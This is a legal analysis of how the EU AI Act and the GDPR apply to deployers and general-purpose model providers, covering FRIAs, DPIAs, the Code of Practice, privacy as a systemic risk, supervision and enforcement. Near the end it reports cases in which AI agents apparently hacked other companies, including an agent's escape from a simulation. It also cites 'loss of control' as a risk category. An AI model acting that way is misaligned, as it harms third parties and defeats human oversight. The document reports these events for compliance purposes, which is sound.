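The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees much of the AI Act, prepared the draft FRIA template with input from the Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the Commission, the questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and submit the completed version to the market surveillance authority. The Commission also plans an automated version on its AI Act website. It has invited deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems, and those interested must say so by 4 December 2026.

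Until the template is final, the school can organise its FRIA under points (a) to (f) of Article 27(1), which should make the answers easy to transfer to the template later. Article 27(5) requires the template to allow cross-references to the DPIA where relevant. The EDPB's draft DPIA template is a separate form, so the school may still have to match the sections of one with the questions of the other.

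Providers are waiting for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the Official Journal of the European Union, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the AI Act requirements it covers. International ISO standards do not have this effect by themselves. The European Parliament and Council cited the delay in these harmonised standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. In October 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted measures to speed up the most important drafts, aiming to have them available by the end of 2026.

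The firm should therefore check the Official Journal before it relies on a draft standard. If it finds no reference to a standard for risk management or data governance, it must show by other means that it complies with Articles 9 and 10. A published standard would not help with the legal basis for processing pupils' essays, because the presumption of conformity does not extend to the GDPR. The presumption also does not cover the school's FRIA.

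### The joint guidelines

The joint guidelines of the Commission and the EDPB on the two laws are late. The EDPB is preparing them with the AI Office (EDPB, *109th Plenary meeting*). In November 2025, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, expected them early the next year (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). By March 2026, an EU official expected a draft for consultation "in the coming months" and said it would not wait for the pending legislative changes (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*).

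No draft appears to have been published by early December 2026. Pliauškaitė's round-up of November's developments in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* (3 December) does not mention one. In June, a final version by the end of the year still seemed possible, but it is now very unlikely because a consultation has to come first.

Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, told an IAPP conference that the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. The guidelines may allow organisations to put a DPIA and a FRIA in one document.

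The school can already use one document with a shared description, as in the Catalan form. It should keep the necessity check and the two conclusions in separate sections, so that it can send the FRIA to the market surveillance authority without the rest. It should also record which official drafts it used, because the final template and guidelines may require different answers.

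## What providers of general-purpose models must assess

The firm that sells the school system depends on the LLM's developer for most of what it can tell customers about the model. The AI Act requires all developers that put general-purpose models on the market to document them, but only those whose models pose systemic risk must also assess risks.

### Two levels of duties

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the duties as they now stand. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

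- keep technical documentation, including the results of the model's evaluation, and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request
- inform companies that want to build the model into their systems
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. They still have to publish the summary, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*.

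None of these duties includes a privacy risk assessment. Article 53 does not specify which tests a provider must run, so a provider that never tested for memorisation has no result to document. The GDPR partly fills this gap, because a provider that trains on web text will normally need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). But the provider does not have to publish the DPIA or show it to customers.

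Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, a class defined mostly by training compute. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks. These duties cover privacy risks only if those risks count as systemic.

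### Privacy in the Code of Practice

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how providers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it that year, while Meta declined. Signatories can rely on the code until a harmonised standard exists, but according to the recitals to the EU's AI Omnibus, such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

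The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) names four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents with such materials.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
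- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Privacy is not one of the four risks. An appendix includes "privacy and the protection of personal data" in a long list of examples, alongside major accidents, non-discrimination and the environment. Signatories must draw on these examples when they compile a list of risks that could be systemic. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic. A signatory therefore has to consider privacy but may conclude that it needs no further assessment. Signatories must describe this process to the AI Office, but the Code does not expressly require them to give a reason for every risk they reject.

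Some evidence would make it hard for a provider to conclude that privacy is not a systemic risk. Signatories to the Code must take into account serious incidents, near misses, their own monitoring after release, and relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel. If researchers extracted thousands of private addresses from a model, its provider could hardly ignore the finding in its next assessment. The Code also lists capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" as a possible source of systemic risk.

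A provider that classifies a privacy risk as systemic must develop scenarios, run state-of-the-art tests, estimate the risk's probability and severity, and set acceptance criteria with a safety margin. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must reduce it before going ahead, for instance by filtering the training data or restricting access to the model. Its Model Report to the AI Office must include the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Samples from a memorisation test could contain people's phone numbers, so the provider should check whether it can mask them.

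Civil society groups objected to the weak position of fundamental rights while the Code was still a draft. In a joint letter of March 2025, published by the digital rights organisation CDT (2025), they pointed out that an international scientific report on AI safety counts privacy violations among the well-established harms of general-purpose AI. This is a good reason to require privacy tests, but it does not settle whether privacy violations are a systemic risk under the Act, because a harm can be common and well documented without being systemic.

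### Can a privacy risk be systemic?

The Code breaks the Act's definition of systemic risk into three essential characteristics. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, which can come from the model's reach or its effects on fundamental rights. This impact must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that use the model.

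Large-scale leakage of memorised data can meet the second and third conditions. If a chatbot revealed somebody's private details in one conversation out of ten million, a billion conversations a day would lead to about 100 disclosures daily. Thousands of products may use the same model, and any of them could reveal the same memorised address.

The first condition is much harder to meet, because small models memorise too. Memorisation may increase with model size, as Staufer found, but that does not necessarily make the risk specific to the most advanced models. The Code treats such an increase as a "contributing" characteristic, which can support the classification but does not replace an essential characteristic.

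Profiling is a stronger candidate for a systemic risk. An advanced agent may be able to find a person's accounts on several websites, link them by writing style and infer where the person lives, whom they vote for and whether they are ill. If each profile cost one cent, profiling a million people would cost €10,000. The Code's other contributing characteristics also fit profiling well, since a few people can cause the harm, it can happen quickly, and it can't be undone once a buyer has seen the profile.

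Providers need to assess the risk of profiling even though the GDPR already makes whoever uses the model for profiling responsible. That rule works for an insurance company with a data protection officer, but badly for an anonymous stalker or a foreign government, and a DPIA for one company's use does not cover the combined effect of thousands of users. Older and smaller models can also guess traits from someone's writing, so a provider can test whether its new model adds to the risk by giving it and several smaller models the same profiling task, using volunteers or invented people. If only the new model can reliably identify people from scattered clues, the risk is specific to its capabilities.

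On balance, mass profiling can meet the definition, while leakage of memorised text will usually remain a matter for the GDPR. There is no official decision on either point. A provider that rules out profiling as a risk of this kind without running such a comparison has little evidence for its conclusion.

Part of the profiling risk already falls under harmful manipulation, which includes personalised targeting and the exploitation of protected characteristics. However, testing whether a model can persuade people does not measure how much it can find out about them. For example, a model that writes unconvincing political messages might still be very good at working out who is pregnant.

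### What safety frameworks cover

Signatories must describe their risk management in a Safety and Security Framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text from an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, draws mainly on the Code and is written for a developer concerned with potential catastrophic risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a similar focus. It tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but set no threshold for privacy.

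The available tests also tend to cover the four named risks. A report by the JRC, the Commission's research centre, proposes using both safety benchmarks and capability measures to identify systemic risks. It notes that these benchmarks are still in development and that various initiatives address categories such as those named in the Code. A company that relies on existing tests will therefore find it easier to test for help with cyberattacks than for mass profiling.

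A system card, the report that a developer publishes about a model, may contain privacy tests outside this framework. In its August 2024 card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported how well the model refused to identify people by their voices. Such results are useful in a DPIA for a voice assistant, but they don't show whether the model will repeat a phone number from its training data. An assessor should check what the developer tested, because a section headed "privacy" may cover only refusals.

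### Incidents and monitoring

The rules on incidents cover privacy more firmly, because an infringement of the GDPR can count as a serious incident. A signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within 15 days of learning that its model directly or indirectly led to such an infringement. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting personal data breaches still applies, so one leak may require two reports with different deadlines.

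The monitoring itself affects privacy. To detect misuse, a provider may examine users' conversations. The Code also requires it to keep information on serious incidents for at least five years, subject to other EU law. The Code mentions privacy-preserving logging as one possible monitoring method. The provider should cover its monitoring in its own DPIA and remove names from incident files where investigators do not need them. A deployer should ask whether its supplier keeps prompts for this monitoring.

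### Following one test result

Suppose a developer tests its LLM on 10,000 training passages that contain contact details, and the model completes 40 of them correctly. The housing association would want to know this before it lets tenants use an assistant built on the model. The developer would have to give the result to the software firm, and the firm would have to pass it on to the association.

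The developer may not have to document the result of a memorisation test in any clear form. The Model Documentation Form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) has no row for evaluation results. Article 53(1)(a) does require the documentation to include them, but only authorities can request that documentation. If the model poses systemic risk, the Model Report must contain every test result relevant to understanding its systemic risks. The developer need not include a memorisation test under that requirement if it has decided that leakage is not a systemic risk.

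The software firm has a better claim to information than the association. Article 53(1)(b) entitles companies that build on a model to the information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations well and to comply with the AI Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which do not include evaluation results. Signatories must also answer requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days, but can protect their trade secrets.

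The firm could argue that a tendency to reproduce phone numbers is a limitation. That argument is fairly strong for the school system, because its provider must manage risks to fundamental rights under Article 9 and can rely on the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. It is weaker for the housing assistant, which is not high-risk, because the firm mainly needs the result to help its customer comply with the GDPR, and the duty in Article 53 refers only to obligations under the AI Act.

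Even if the firm receives the result, it may be unable to pass it on. Recipients of the documentation must keep trade secrets and business information confidential, and a developer may claim that this duty covers its test results. For the school system, Article 13 requires the firm to describe known limitations and risks to fundamental rights in its instructions. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for the housing assistant.

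Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor must assist the controller with its DPIA, taking into account the information available to the processor. If the firm only runs the service for the association, it must help with what it knows. If the developer hosts the model and processes prompts on the association's behalf, the association can argue that the developer must help too. But the developer may reply that it ran the test as the controller for training, a separate activity. If the firm downloaded the model and runs it itself, the developer does not process the association's data, so Article 28 does not apply to the developer.

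Information can therefore stop at the developer without anyone breaking a rule. This is most likely when the model is downloadable and the product is not high-risk. If the model is also open-source and poses no systemic risk, the developer does not even have to inform the software firm. The association's best remedy is to require the firm to obtain the test result, or run its own test, before the contract takes effect. If the association puts the assistant into service under its own name and so becomes its provider, it can also make its own request under Article 53(1)(b).

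### What the public summary and the form contain

The training summary is public, so the association can read it. According to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*, providers fill in the template with structured information on the training data, including the types of content and their sources. For scraped text, large companies list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content.

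The next table compares the summary and the form with what the association needs for its DPIA.

| What the DPIA needs | Public summary | Form: what system providers receive | Form: what only authorities can request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of data used | Yes, with the main sources | Types and origins, such as web crawling or user data | How the developer obtained and selected the data |
| Whether a particular website was used | Only if it is among the largest sources | No | Not specifically |
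| Filtering of personal data | No specific entry | General description of data cleaning | Any methods for detecting unsuitable sources, including personal data that would lead to unlawful processing |
| Legal basis for training | No | No | No |
| Memorisation results | No | No | No row |
| Storage and location of prompts | No | No | No |

The third row, which the form reserves for authorities, contains the most useful information for a privacy assessor. Publishing every detail of a filter could help people get around it, but that does not justify withholding basic facts, such as whether the developer removed phone numbers and what share its filter missed. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of the documentation, and these facts would be a good place to start.

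The summary is also of limited use to people whose data a developer may have scraped. Someone who wrote about her divorce on a small forum will probably not find that forum among the largest domains. The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping call for a fuller list of sources, so a developer that publishes only this summary may not meet them.

The association can use the summary in its DPIA to identify obvious concerns, such as training on user conversations, but it still has to ask about the legal basis, test results and storage of prompts.

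### Who supervises what

Several authorities can be responsible for one product:

| What is under review | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| The developer's duties for its general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the same company or group as its model | AI Office, with exceptions |
| The school system, built on another company's model | National market surveillance authority |
| The school's duties as a deployer | National market surveillance authority |
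| Personal data processing by any of them | Data protection authority |

The AI Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervisory powers over AI systems based on general-purpose models. Under the original Article 75, the AI Office could supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and the model. The amended article gives the AI Office exclusive competence and also covers systems and models developed by different companies in the same group. The exceptions include Annex I products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and certain systems from financial institutions. The AI Office is also responsible for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

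The AI Office's exclusive competence applies only to the AI Act, so the Office cannot decide whether a developer's own chatbot breached the GDPR's accuracy principle. If the chatbot falsely states that someone has a criminal record, that person can complain to a data protection authority, and the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule determines which national authority leads the case.

If a market surveillance authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever information the Office considers relevant within 30 days. A data protection authority can make this request under Article 75 only if it is also the market surveillance authority, as it may be for certain systems in law enforcement and migration.

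A data protection authority may be one of the fundamental rights bodies that can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority under Article 77. If the documents do not establish whether there was an infringement, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing. That testing could include a memorisation test that the developer never ran. Article 77 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so it would help with the school system but not the housing assistant.

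For the assistant, the data protection authority has to use its own investigative powers under the GDPR. According to the recitals to the AI Omnibus, Article 77 does not restrict these powers, so the authority can still demand information directly from companies. It is less clear how freely the AI Office may share its findings. Under Article 75a, it may use information from its investigations of AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. Yet Article 77 requires market surveillance authorities to exchange information with fundamental rights bodies, including where this is necessary to enforce other EU laws. A data protection authority that needs a document should therefore request it from the company instead of waiting for the AI Office.

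### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first known test of these powers concerns cyberattacks. Euronews first reported the case on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies.

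The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and that investigations could begin before the end of the month. The incidents involved the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms. A break-in of this kind can also be a personal data breach if the agent reaches customer or staff records, and a data protection authority would then have its own case.

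Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act does not cover the tests because of its research exemption. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the argument is weaker for any model that was already on the market at the time of the tests. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although it is debatable whether an agent's accidental escape from a simulation counts as such testing. Article 55 also weakens the argument, because it expressly requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use.

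If the exemption applies, a leak of personal data while a developer tests an unreleased model might fall outside Article 55. The developer would still have to comply with the GDPR, because Article 2(8) requires such testing to follow other EU law.
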